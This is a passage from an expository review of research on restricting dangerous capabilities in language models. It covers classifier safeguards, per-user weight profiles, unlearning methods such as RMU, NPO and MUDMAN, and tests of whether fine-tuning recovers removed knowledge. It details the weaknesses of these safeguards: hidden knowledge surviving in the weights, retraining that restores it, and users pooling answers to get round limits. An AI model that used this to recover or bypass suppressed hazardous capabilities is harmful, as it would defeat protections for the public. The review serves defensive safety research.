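| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 69.6 times | – | 32.6 times |

On SWE-bench Pro, Fable scored almost the same as Mythos. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 completed them. If those attempts had matched Opus 4.8's average, Fable would have scored about 86.9%, but it scored 84.3%. Opus 4.8 may be weaker on the kind of task that gets flagged, or changing models partway through may have lowered the score. The difference is small enough that it could also be chance.

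The test in the last row is the closest to AI development. Opus 4.8 achieved less than half the speed-up that Mythos 5 did, and even the older Opus 4.7 beat it with a 50.7-times speed-up. Anthropic says this is because Opus 4.8 usually stops after one round of improvements. But the test uses a small model, while the safeguard targets frontier development, so it is unclear whether Fable's users would lose this much on similar work.

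Anthropic states that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, because the classifiers fired consistently across all its cybersecurity tests. It published no separate Fable scores for these tests. When Anthropic set Fable to block flagged requests instead of passing them on, Fable made no progress on the tasks, though nobody in that experiment was trying to evade the safeguards.

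### A profile for each user

Classifiers have to judge every request, and they sometimes judge wrongly. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tried to do without that judgement by giving each user a profile, a setting that switches off chosen parts of the model for everything the user asks. (Roland and colleagues pursue a similar aim with modules that they build in during pretraining.)

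The method works on the large tables of weights in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in the study, has 84 of these tables. The team replaced each table W with the product of two others, B and A. Gan and colleagues' dial adds such a product to the original weights, whereas here the product takes their place. If x is the list of numbers that enters the table, the output is

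Wx ≈ b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + b_R(a_R·x).

Here a₁ is the first row of A and b₁ is the first column of B. Each term measures one feature of the input and adds a corresponding amount to the output. The number of terms, R, is the rank. Cutting the rank to r means keeping only the first r terms.

Dropping terms from an ordinary model quickly ruins it. So the team first trained the model further, running each batch of text once at full rank and once with some of the ranks cut. After this training, performance declined gradually as more terms were dropped. Each table had ten possible ranks, which gives 10⁸⁴ profiles from one set of weights. Adding a user requires a new search for a profile but no new training.

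A profile can target one subject only if some of the dropped terms matter more to that subject than to others. To find such terms, the team used the model's internals to estimate the effect of many cuts, then tested the promising ones and combined them. The search rewarded a low score on the target field and penalised losses elsewhere. It gave no credit for scores below chance, since those are a sign of hidden knowledge. Profiles also had to keep perplexity on ordinary text within 10% of its original value. The resulting biology profile dropped a total of 4,096 terms from four of the 84 tables.

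### The effect on questions the search hadn't seen

Vanagas and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B and on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of similar size from a different family. They aimed profiles at the three WMDP fields. They measured collateral damage on seven MMLU subjects, three close to the targets (college biology, chemistry and computer science) and four distant, such as philosophy and international law.

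Before measuring anything, they split every test in two. The search used only one half, and the team scored the chosen profiles once on the other. These are the changes in Qwen3-1.7B's scores, in percentage points:

| Profile aimed at | Target field, search half | Target field, held-out half | Related subjects, search half | Related subjects, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −7.5 | −3.8 | +2.9 | −1.7 |
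| Chemistry | −16.0 | −5.3 | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| Cybersecurity | −3.4 | +1.0 | +2.3 | −0.6 |

On the search half, the profiles lowered scores in the dangerous subjects and slightly raised them in related harmless ones. On the held-out half, the biology effect shrank by about half and the chemistry effect by two thirds, while the cybersecurity profile made the model slightly better at cybersecurity. Scores in all three related harmless subjects fell instead of rising.

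The likely cause is selection. Suppose a hundred profiles all lower a score by 4 points, and chance shifts each measurement by a few points in either direction. The profile that looks best might show a loss of 10 points, mostly by chance. On new questions, its average loss would be 4. The team had tried to guard against this by resampling the questions 1,000 times and choosing a profile that did well even in its less favourable samples, but that wasn't enough.

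Even the effects that survived are small. The unrestricted model got about 65% of the held-out biology questions right, and under the biology profile it got about 61%, a drop of less than a tenth of the distance to chance.

The profiles weren't very selective either. On the held-out questions, the biology profile lowered the model's chemistry score by 4.5 points, slightly more than it lowered the biology score. The cybersecurity profile lowered biology by 3.8 points and chemistry by 4.9, but didn't lower cybersecurity. Differences of a point or so may be noise, but these results give little reason to think that each profile specifically limited its intended subject.

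SmolLM2 showed the same pattern. Its drop in biology score shrank from 10.1 points on the search half to 6.1 on the held-out half. Its chemistry profile appeared to lower the chemistry score by 7.4 points on the search half but raised it by 4.1 on the held-out half.

One of the team's ideas for detecting hidden knowledge also failed on new questions. They had predicted that if a profile merely hides an answer, combining it with another profile should tend to bring the answer back. On the half of the questions used for the search, the correlation was 0.88, which chance alone would produce about one time in ten thousand. But the same search had inflated both measurements, which made them agree. On the held-out half, the correlation was −0.39, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 profiles. Vanagas and colleagues reported the failure and withdrew the claim, which they could do only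 because they had set half the questions aside.

### Why cybersecurity was harder to suppress

No cybersecurity profile stayed within the 10% limit on perplexity. The one in the table exceeds it slightly, at 12%, and still didn't work. To check whether the search had missed a better profile, the team cut each of Qwen's 84 tables separately, at each of the nine reduced ranks. Of these 756 cuts, 586 stayed within the limit.

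They measured what fraction of a field's usual margin each cut removed, where the margin is the lead of the right answer's score over the wrong ones. A strong cut, at the 90th percentile, removed 24% of the margin in chemistry and 20% in biology, but only 8% in cybersecurity. A poor search is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

But the comparison was somewhat skewed because the model started with a lower score in cybersecurity, answering 43% of the questions correctly compared with 68% in biology and 53% in chemistry. A cut can't lower the score on questions the model already gets wrong. So the team repeated the analysis with 87 questions from each field that the unrestricted model had answered correctly. This time, the cuts affected cybersecurity about as much as biology, while chemistry remained much easier to disrupt.

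Much of the apparent resistance therefore came from the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, and chemistry was the unusual field. It is unclear why. The remaining difference might arise because knowledge of cybersecurity is spread over more tables, lies in the early terms that every cut preserves, or lies in parts of the model that the method doesn't touch. The team hasn't yet run the experiments that would distinguish these explanations. They also did this analysis on the search half after seeing the main results, so it's best read as a source of hypotheses.

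### Two harmless limits that do harm together

A user may need more than one limit. If one profile blocks biology and another blocks chemistry, a user subject to both gets the lower of the two ranks in every table. This combination may cause harm even if each profile was harmless by itself.

Suppose the model answers a history question correctly with a margin of 1.0. The biology and chemistry profiles each reduce the margin by 0.6, so with either one alone the margin is 0.4 and the answer is still right. Together they reduce it by 1.2, to −0.2, and the model gives a wrong answer.

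A test score doesn't reveal this in advance, because it counts right answers without measuring their margins. If every question on the history test had a margin of 1.0, the model would score 100% under either profile alone and 0% under both together. The same happens for any starting margin m when each profile removes more than m/2 but less than m. Vanagas and colleagues use this construction to prove that no general formula can put a useful limit on the joint damage based on the separate damage alone.

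In the experiments, combining profiles also did more damage than applying any one alone. On subjects related to the targets, Qwen answered 92 held-out questions correctly under the biology profile and again under the chemistry profile, but missed three of them when the team combined the two. The effect was much larger in SmolLM2. None of its three profiles alone changed the score on distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points. Combining profiles also made Qwen less fluent. Its perplexity rose by 9% under the biology profile and 10% under the chemistry profile, but by 18% under the two together and 37% when the team added the cybersecurity profile.

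On the held-out questions, adding a second or third profile usually increased the loss in the target field. Adding the chemistry profile, for example, increased Qwen's biology loss from 3.8 points to 6.8. The team could prove that this must happen only by assuming that cutting more never raises a score, but 383 of the 2,016 measured effects of single cuts were improvements. Even so, no held-out combination weakened suppression by more than 2.4 points.

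A developer has to test every combination of limits that a user might receive. It may be better to search for a combined profile from the start. Combinations of separately chosen profiles never stayed within the perplexity limit in 24 runs on Qwen and 4 on SmolLM2, but a joint search could find some that did. Users can also pool their answers, which lets a group answer at least whatever its best-placed member can. A developer concerned about this has to test groups as well.

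### What stays in the weights

Vanagas and colleagues also tested whether the model lost points because it lacked the knowledge or because it computed the correct answer but didn't give it. They trained a simple probe to read the right answer from the model's final internal state. If the model's own answers get worse and the probe's don't, the knowledge is still there. For comparison, they created a case of pure hiding by shuffling the unrestricted model's answer letters after it had finished computing. On held-out questions, the biology profile showed 13% as much hiding as this comparison case, the chemistry profile 7% and the cybersecurity profile −5%.

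They conclude that the profiles remove knowledge rather than mask it. At most, this applies to the few points that the profiles took away, since the probes could still recover plenty of the knowledge at the model's last layer. The conclusion also depends on what such a simple probe can detect. The chemistry probe was especially weak. It got 34.3% right on the unrestricted model, while the model itself scored 47.8%.

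The dropped terms remain in the weights, and raising every rank to its maximum restores the full model at once, so this also isn't removal in the sense of making a skill hard to bring back. The authors state that a profile doesn't withstand retraining, and they limit their claims to users who can send the model questions but can't change its weights or their own profile. A company could use such profiles on its own servers, but they would offer no protection in a model whose weights it publishes.

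## Removing a chosen capability after training

A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens before publishing its weights has to change the weights. Unlearning methods do this after training and cost far less than training a new model without texts about those pathogens.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, survey these methods and give the quantity that most of them try to minimise:

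J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

The forget loss, L_f, falls as the model loses the unwanted material. The retain loss, L_r, falls as the model does better on the retain set. The optional term Ω grows as the weights move away from their original values. The three multipliers set how much each term counts. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

### Making the unwanted text less probable

In ordinary training, developers lower a loss that measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Developers compute it by backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers. Each training step then moves every weight slightly against the gradient.

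Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, uses only the forget set, the texts to be unlearned. It moves the weights in the direction that increases the model's loss on those texts, so the model gets steadily worse at predicting them. The corresponding forget loss, which training minimizes, is the average log probability the model assigns to the forget set.

But log p has no lowest value. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers log p by 2.3, as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, even though the model had already almost stopped producing the text. The training therefore keeps changing weights long after it needs to and can ruin the whole model, a failure researchers call catastrophic collapse.

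*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces this loss with one that levels off. The idea comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats every text in the forget set as a worse answer and supplies no better one. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of

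(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the lower bound for NPO's greater stability.

Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push for each text by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. At the start r is 1, so this factor is also 1. With β = 1, the factor falls to about 0.02 once a text has a hundredth of its original probability. Training then does little more to suppress that text but continues to suppress the ones the model still predicts well. If β is very small, the factor stays close to 1 throughout, so NPO reduces to gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025)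 notes.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits how far the training goes but doesn't control which weights change, and many different changes can make a text improbable.

### Scrambling the model's internal state

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in 2024, together with the WMDP test. RMU intervenes at an intermediate layer of the model. It is old by the field's standards, but researchers still use it as a baseline.

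Each layer of a model turns a piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Write M_old(x) for the activations that the original model produces for text x at one chosen layer, and M_new(x) for those of the model in training. RMU's two losses are averages of

- ‖M_new(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set, where u is a random direction and c sets its strength, and
- ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over the retain set.

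The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Hazardous text thus produces roughly the same meaningless activations whatever its topic, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, shows mathematically that these meaningless activations lower the model's confidence in its next token. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the method as flooding the model with "junk", and reports that removing the junk restores much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

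In an earlier version of the method, called CUT, Li and colleagues gave the model the sentences "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", took the difference between the resulting activations, and pushed activations on hazardous text in that direction. They expected this to be more precise than a generic direction, but the published version uses a random one. In CUT they computed the losses at a single layer and changed only that layer and the two before it, which reduced the computation enough to use the method on a model with 34 billion weights.

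The table gives scores before and after unlearning. The RMU figures come from the team's release page for the model, *Zephyr RMU*. MT-Bench is a test of conversation.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |
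| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |

These were good results for 2024. Of the three older methods the team tried on Zephyr, the most effective on biology only lowered the model's biology score to 45.2%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by nearly five points. Another only lowered the biology score to 59.5%, and it reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

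In a public summary of the project, Li and colleagues describe MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched". That description fits Zephyr better than Yi-34B, which lost almost four points, and it omits the steep losses in virology and computer security. The team didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

### Why neighbouring skills suffer

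*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that RMU pushes activations without regard to which features they contain, although different kinds of knowledge share the same activations. This may explain why RMU damages neighbouring skills, but gradient ascent and NPO damage them too, so the cause seems to be more general.

Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, trained a model not to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A model can stop giving this answer by losing the fact about France, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the habit of putting a noun after "is". The model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly, and the effect tended to be slightly stronger for countries closer to France. The damage hardly carried over to languages with other alphabets,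 so the team suspects that the model had mostly lost the meaning of the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence.

The arithmetic of a training step shows how this happens. Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_R the gradient on some other text. A small step of gradient ascent, of size η, changes the loss on the other text by approximately

η × (g_F · g_R),

where the dot means that one multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the two texts depend on entirely different weights, every product is zero and the other text is safe. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, the sum is positive and the model gets worse at both. Sentences about the capitals of France and Italy are nearly the same task for a model, so one would expect a large sum. The same should hold for dangerous and harmless virology.

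Most methods repair some of this damage by training on the retain set at the same time. Sondej, Yang and Windys argue that this takes a lot of compute and leaves some of the damage in place, because the retain set can't cover everything the model knew.

Even a perfectly precise method would face the problem that much of this knowledge is dual-use. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may also combine pieces of information that each seem harmless into something dangerous. Removing all the pieces could seriously harm legitimate uses, but leaving them lets the model combine them. They conclude that unlearning can't be a comprehensive solution for dual-use knowledge.

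Knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses poses a different problem from overlap in the weights. The capitals of France and Italy are separate facts, so a better method could in principle remove one and keep the other. But the same technique for reconstructing viruses serves both vaccine research and weapons, so removing it for one use removes it for the other. In designing WMDP, Li and colleagues sort knowledge into basic facts to keep, hazardous instructions to remove, and a middle layer of expert knowledge that leads up to those instructions. WMDP's questions cover the middle layer, and the plan is to remove that layer in order to get rid of the hazardous instructions, which means deliberately giving up a good deal of expert virology.

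Li and colleagues accept that removing a capability may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model, much as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. This answers much of the objection, but the developer then has to control who can use the original.

### Methods that did not last

Sondej, Yang and Windys spent eight months looking for an unlearning method that survives fine-tuning. They ran hundreds of small experiments and published a list of the methods that didn't work, so others needn't repeat them. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the accompanying paper, gives the reasoning behind each method on the list.

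They tested most of these ideas on Pythia-14M, a tiny model with 14 million weights. They wanted to remove its ability to predict Python code while keeping its ability to predict Wikipedia text. An automated search ran hundreds of trials for each method. In each trial, the model unlearned Python and then trained on it again for a fixed time. The trial's score was the model's final loss on Python. The search rejected any trial that raised the loss on Wikipedia text by more than 0.05. Nearly every method made the model bad at Python, but retraining usually undid this almost immediately.

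During training, each weight in a model changes in proportion to the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient coming back from the output side. If either is zero, the weight can't change. This suggested that a model could be kept from relearning a forbidden subject by setting it up so that one of the two would be zero during fine-tuning on that subject.

Sondej and colleagues tried three ways to block the gradients that update a model's weights. The first silenced the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer takes input from and adds output to, so that the next weights would receive no activation. The second adjusted the outgoing weights of individual neurons until their activity no longer affected the loss, which cuts off the returning gradient. The third adjusted the first table of weights in each MLP layer so that gradients from different routes would cancel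 out. All three did worse than plain backpropagation on the forget set. The team sees a parallel in earlier work on meta-learning, where methods that account for how gradients will change proved no better than simpler ones.

Backpropagation tends to switch a skill off but leave the parts of the network that produce it in place, so finding and deleting those parts seemed better. The team first deleted neurons that were active on Python and inactive on Wikipedia text. They then deleted individual weights, ranking each by the product of the activations before and after it. Deleting weights worked much better than deleting neurons, probably because a single neuron serves too many purposes. Backpropagation was still better at finding where to intervene.

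The researchers also tried a compromise called fading backpropagation, which weakens the gradients that pass through each MLP layer, so that a weight's nearby effects count more than its distant ones. They hoped this would make training remove a skill at its source, but found no evidence that it helped.

**Erasing without adding.** A model can stop giving an answer because the answer is gone or because something else overrides it. Gan and colleagues' dial overrode answers by raising the score of the letter D. Sondej and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only changes that made weights smaller, or only changes that made activations smaller. Their final method uses neither restriction. They note that the weight restriction is flawed because an untrained network is full of non-zero weights but has no skills.

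A third attempt changed the loss. An unlearning method can normally raise the loss on the word "Paris" either by lowering its logit or by raising the logit of another word. The team instead lowered the correct token's logit relative to the average of all logits. This sometimes worked better than the usual losses, but not consistently across datasets, and the team considers it worth developing.

The team also tested circuit breakers, an established method that resembles RMU but turns the activations on the forget set at right angles to their original direction. It helped a little but didn't withstand fine-tuning.

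These negative results are useful but limited. The team tested most methods individually, often without the meta-learning that later turned out to help, so some combinations may work. A model with 14 million weights may also store a skill very differently from one with billions.

### Avoiding damage instead of repairing it

Meta-learning, which earlier methods such as TAR already used, was one of two things that helped fairly consistently. The developer copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set so that the unwanted skill comes back, then computes the unlearning gradient on the copy and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning stalls because backpropagation can't target a skill once it is dormant, and that training the copy reactivates the skill so that removal can continue.

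The other was selectivity. The team's best version of it, disruption masking, updates a weight only when its unlearning gradient g_u and retain gradient g_r have the same sign.

Suppose two weights have unlearning gradients of 3 and 2 and retain gradients of 1 and −4. A step of size α against the unlearning gradient changes the retain loss by about −α(3×1 + 2×(−4)) = +5α, so the model gets worse at what it should keep. A mask that blocks changes to weights whose two gradients have opposite signs leaves only the first weight's change, and the retain loss falls by about 3α. For a small enough step, the masked update can't raise the loss on the retain examples, but it can still harm knowledge that those examples don't represent.

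MUDMAN combines masking with meta-learning and a fixed overall size for the unlearning gradient. Without the fixed size, the gradients shrink late in the process and unlearning slows down. In one experiment on Pythia-14M, the loss on Python after retraining was 8.5 with this adjustment and 4.8 without it. MUDMAN also changes only the first table of weights in each MLP layer, which determines how active the neurons are. Changing certain other tables did a lot of general damage for little benefit.

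They had tried many refinements of these two ideas, and most proved unnecessary:

| Variation | Why it seemed promising | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the sizes of the retain gradients, ignoring their signs | A weight that helps one text and harms another would no longer look neutral | Helpful effects counted as harm; a compromise did much better but still lost to masking |
| Change only a small share of the weights, those that matter least to the retain set and most to the forget set | Even more selective | The best share was about half, roughly what masking selects anyway |
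| Make the unlearning gradient perpendicular to the retain gradient (A-GEM) | An established way to protect old skills | Helped, but less than masking |
| Average the unlearning gradient over many batches | A better picture of what the skill depends on | No benefit, and much more memory |
| Favour weights on which many batches agree | Less influence from chance | Simple addition was as good |
| Add a penalty for changing activations on the retain set | A more accurate measure of disruption | No improvement |
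| Train several adversaries | Less dependence on the quirks of one | No better for the same computation |
| Use a small adapter as the adversary | Saves memory | Usually worse than a full copy, sometimes competitive |
| Pull the adversary back towards the main model | Keeps the two in step | Very effective on Python, unreliable elsewhere |
| Locate the unwanted skill once, at the start | Makes the adversary unnecessary | As good as meta-learning at first, then out of date |

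The failures with averaging and agreement suggest that knowing which weights to leave alone matters more than knowing exactly which ones hold the unwanted skill.

Sondej and colleagues report that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%, and that masking accounts for most of the gain. They repeated the comparison on models with 135 million and one billion weights, and on molecular biology as well as Python. But they used their own adaptation of TAR, which omits the original's first step of adding noise to the activations. They disclosed this change, which allowed a clean test of the components but leaves MUDMAN's advantage over the complete TAR uncertain.

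A commenter on the progress report questioned a chart comparing ordinary unlearning with the masked version. In the ordinary run, the loss on the retain set rises steeply. The commenter objected that the model had by then become much more stupid, and that better settings should have kept the rise small. A team member replied that a slower run would have done less damage but taken much longer. The chart used the same fast schedule for both methods to show how much each disrupts the model, and the team member conceded that it could give the impression that ordinary unlearning always does this much harm. It would be fairer to claim that masking needs less computation for the same unlearning and the same damage. The objection weakens the chart more than the method, because the main experiments on Python rejected any trial with a large rise in retain loss.

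The commenter also found the WMDP results surprisingly weak, given how much worse the model had become at predicting biology texts, and asked for curves that would show whether the retraining had gone on long enough. The author agreed that the drop in accuracy was underwhelming, and said that the method was still not selective enough and that the biology texts in the forget set had little to do with the test questions. A newer version, which strips irrelevant information from the activations before computing the gradients, lowered WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28% with very little damage. This result comes from a plot the author shared in a discussion thread, so it deserves less weight than the published experiments.

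### Do the methods change the right weights?

If selectivity matters, it would help to know whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights those are. Researchers can estimate this, but comparing two estimates shows only whether they agree.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, got around this by planting knowledge in weights they chose. They took two open models, with one billion and seven billion weights, and continued their pretraining on a mixture of general text and profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights they had set aside. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could change any weight. The models' scores on general tests hardly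 changed. The task was then to make the models forget details such as email addresses from three of the groups and keep other details from the remaining three.

To measure precision, the team looked at how much each weight changed during unlearning and whether the change reversed what the planting had done. The precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set ranks higher on one of these measures than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. A perfectly targeted method scores 1, and one that ignores location scores 0.5. The team gave each method its highest score across the measures that applied to it.

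The team tested SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no original model for comparison, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate the knowledge before changing weights. SimNPO was the best of the three at forgetting. Its precision on email addresses in the smaller model was 0.515, marginally higher than that of the other two. So a method can seem successful judging by the model's outputs while changing weights almost without regard to where the knowledge is.

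For comparison, the team built an "oracle" that could change only the weights where the knowledge had been planted. It used gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. Its precision of 0.915 mainly confirms that the measure works. This crude method produced slightly better forgetting than SimNPO, preserved more of the retained details, and did less damage to general ability. After the team retrained the models on other people's details, the oracle's model leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO's leaked no more phone numbers or driver's licences than the oracle's.

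This is good evidence that precision helps when knowledge has a definite location. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, whose knowledge may have no such location, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge. Their test was also easier in one respect than removing dangerous biology. Some methods did poorly in early trials when the forget set and the retain set contained the same kind of detail, so the team always used different kinds, such as email addresses in one and birth cities in the other. Dangerous and harmless virology don't differ this clearly. For sensitive material, the team suggests confining the knowledge to known weights during training instead of looking for it afterwards.

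### Telling damage from learning

A developer can also make a model too resistant to fine-tuning. Methods like MUDMAN and TAR simulate an attack during unlearning so that later fine-tuning won't restore the removed skill. But a model that has become bad at learning anything will also fail to relearn that skill, and it will be of little use to a customer who wants to adapt it.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind WMDP) traces part of this problem to how a developer checks that the model has kept its other knowledge. The natural check is to compare the model's answers before and after the rehearsed attack. But fine-tuning improves many answers, and this comparison treats every change as damage.

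Their alternative, update-matched unlearning, compares the model with a copy that has been through the same change. Let θ₀ be the weights after ordinary unlearning, and θ the same weights plus a trainable defense. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the defended model on the forbidden answers and records the change in its weights, Δ. The defense then minimises

L_F(θ + Δ) + λ L_R(θ + Δ),

where L_F is the forget loss and L_R is the distance between the defended model's predictions on the retain set and those of a reference model. In the older approach the reference is θ₀. In the new one it is θ₀ + Δ.

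Suppose the recorded change Δ raises the probability of a correct answer in the retain set from 0.5 to 0.7. If the reference is θ₀, the defense is penalized until it pushes the probability back towards 0.5, which trains it to resist learning. If the reference is θ₀ + Δ, it also gives 0.7, so there is no penalty. The separate forget loss still penalizes any forbidden answer that returns during the rehearsal. At the end, the developer briefly fine-tunes several saved versions on a new task and releases one that still learns well.

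The team added this to four existing methods on two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. One of the two tests, TOFU, uses questions about invented authors, 40 to forget and 3,960 to retain. The table shows results for Llama. The forget scores measure how closely the model's answers match the originals, so lower is better. For the retraining score, the team retrained the model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. Gradient difference (GD) combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

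| Method | Forget score | Forget score after retraining | Retain score | Accuracy after learning to classify news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 19.3 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.0% |
| GD, update-matched | 18.5 | 25.0 | 92.9 | 85.2% |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 79.7% |
| RMU, update-matched | 13.7 | 52.3 | 93.6 | 84.0% |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 87.3 | 83.5% |
| NPO, update-matched | 17.7 | 15.1 | 89.6 | 86.1% |

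Before any unlearning, the model had a retain score of 93.5 and reached 86.7% on news. RMU did almost no damage to retained answers, but a little retraining restored nearly everything it had removed. NPO resisted retraining well even without the new defense, but it damaged retained answers. On the other test, FaithUn, which covers facts about real people, NPO cut Llama's retain score from 89 to 56, while GD cut it only to 81.

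The best evidence for the central idea comes from a comparison that changed only the reference. With GD on TOFU and Llama, both references gave about equal resistance to retraining, with forget scores afterward of 23.9 for the unchanged reference and 25.0 for the matched one. But accuracy on news was 78.9% with the unchanged reference and 85.2% with the matched one. Cutting the unchanged reference's weight to a tenth raised news accuracy to 81.4%, but it also raised the forget score after retraining to 44.1, almost as high as with no defense.

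The news scores are somewhat biased in the method's favour, because the team also used news classification, with different examples, to choose which version to release. Three other tasks not used in that choice also improved. The abstract reports an average reduction of 30.4 points in harmful relearning and refers to all four methods, but the published scores give that average only when NPO, which had little relearning left to prevent, is excluded. With NPO included, the average is about 23.5 points.

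The rehearsed attacks trained only small adapters, and the team tested the defense against fine-tuning of all the weights on only one model and one test. In that test, the forbidden knowledge was 40 questions and answers about fictional people, a much smaller and more clearly bounded target than the biology of pathogens.

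## Testing whether a removed capability can be recovered

Li, Tao and colleagues used the unlearning method RMU to make a model forget information about invented authors. Retraining the model on a few of the answers it was meant to forget brought back nearly all the others, which suggests that they were still in the weights. But retraining can also teach a model new things, so anyone who runs a relearning test has to determine whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it during the test.

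### Training on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearned facts can be recovered. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it only on the remaining fifth.

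Suppose a model has unlearned the years of several hundred events, including the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Retraining it on the other years doesn't supply the WHO's founding year, so if the model then answers correctly, the year must still have been stored in it. Retraining can recover a hidden year because unlearning may leave the model with a general tendency to answer such questions badly, and practice on the other events reverses that tendency. If the year is really gone, the retrained model will only be able to guess.

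The test uses a strict definition of removal. If the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the original model would have learned a different year, so its weights would be slightly different. After complete removal, the weights should no longer depend on which year was correct. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the correct answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Weights that meet this standard contain no information about the answer, so restoring the fact should take about as much effort as teaching it for the first time.

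Deeb and Roger mainly used a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and four sets of questions:

- twentieth-century events and their years
- WMDP questions, thinned out so that no two relied on the same piece of information
- MMLU questions, with retraining and testing on different fields
- the birth years of invented people, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning

The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Each retraining set had 628 questions and each test set had 157. Unlearning used plain prose but the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't pass just by making the model avoid one style of text.

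Success was measured by the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method. Even when RMU was made so aggressive that accuracy on material the model was meant to retain dropped to 25%, retraining recovered most of the historical dates.

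The recovery rate counts lucky guesses as recovery. A model with no knowledge left still scores 25% by guessing, which counts as a 38% recovery if the original model scored 65%. With the same original score, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. That is about 80% of the way from chance to the original score, so most of the knowledge still survived.

By the same arithmetic, the results for the invented birth years look better. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%, and guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly every answer, so little or nothing was recovered. RMU's recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove. If so, the many experiments that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overestimate how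 well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

To check whether retraining was itself teaching the birth years, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned them. It scored at most 31.2% on the held-out people, so retraining on some birth years had taught it almost nothing about the others. They also trained a model to hide particular birth years while still giving others, which cut its accuracy on the hidden ones to 35%. A little retraining brought that accuracy back to 83%.

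A good score after retraining is strong evidence that knowledge was hidden. A bad score is weaker evidence that it is gone, because if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also needs independent facts, and a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that don't help one another. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the paper, Roger argues that most skills depend on knowledge that can be removed in the same way, such as the syntax of Python. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

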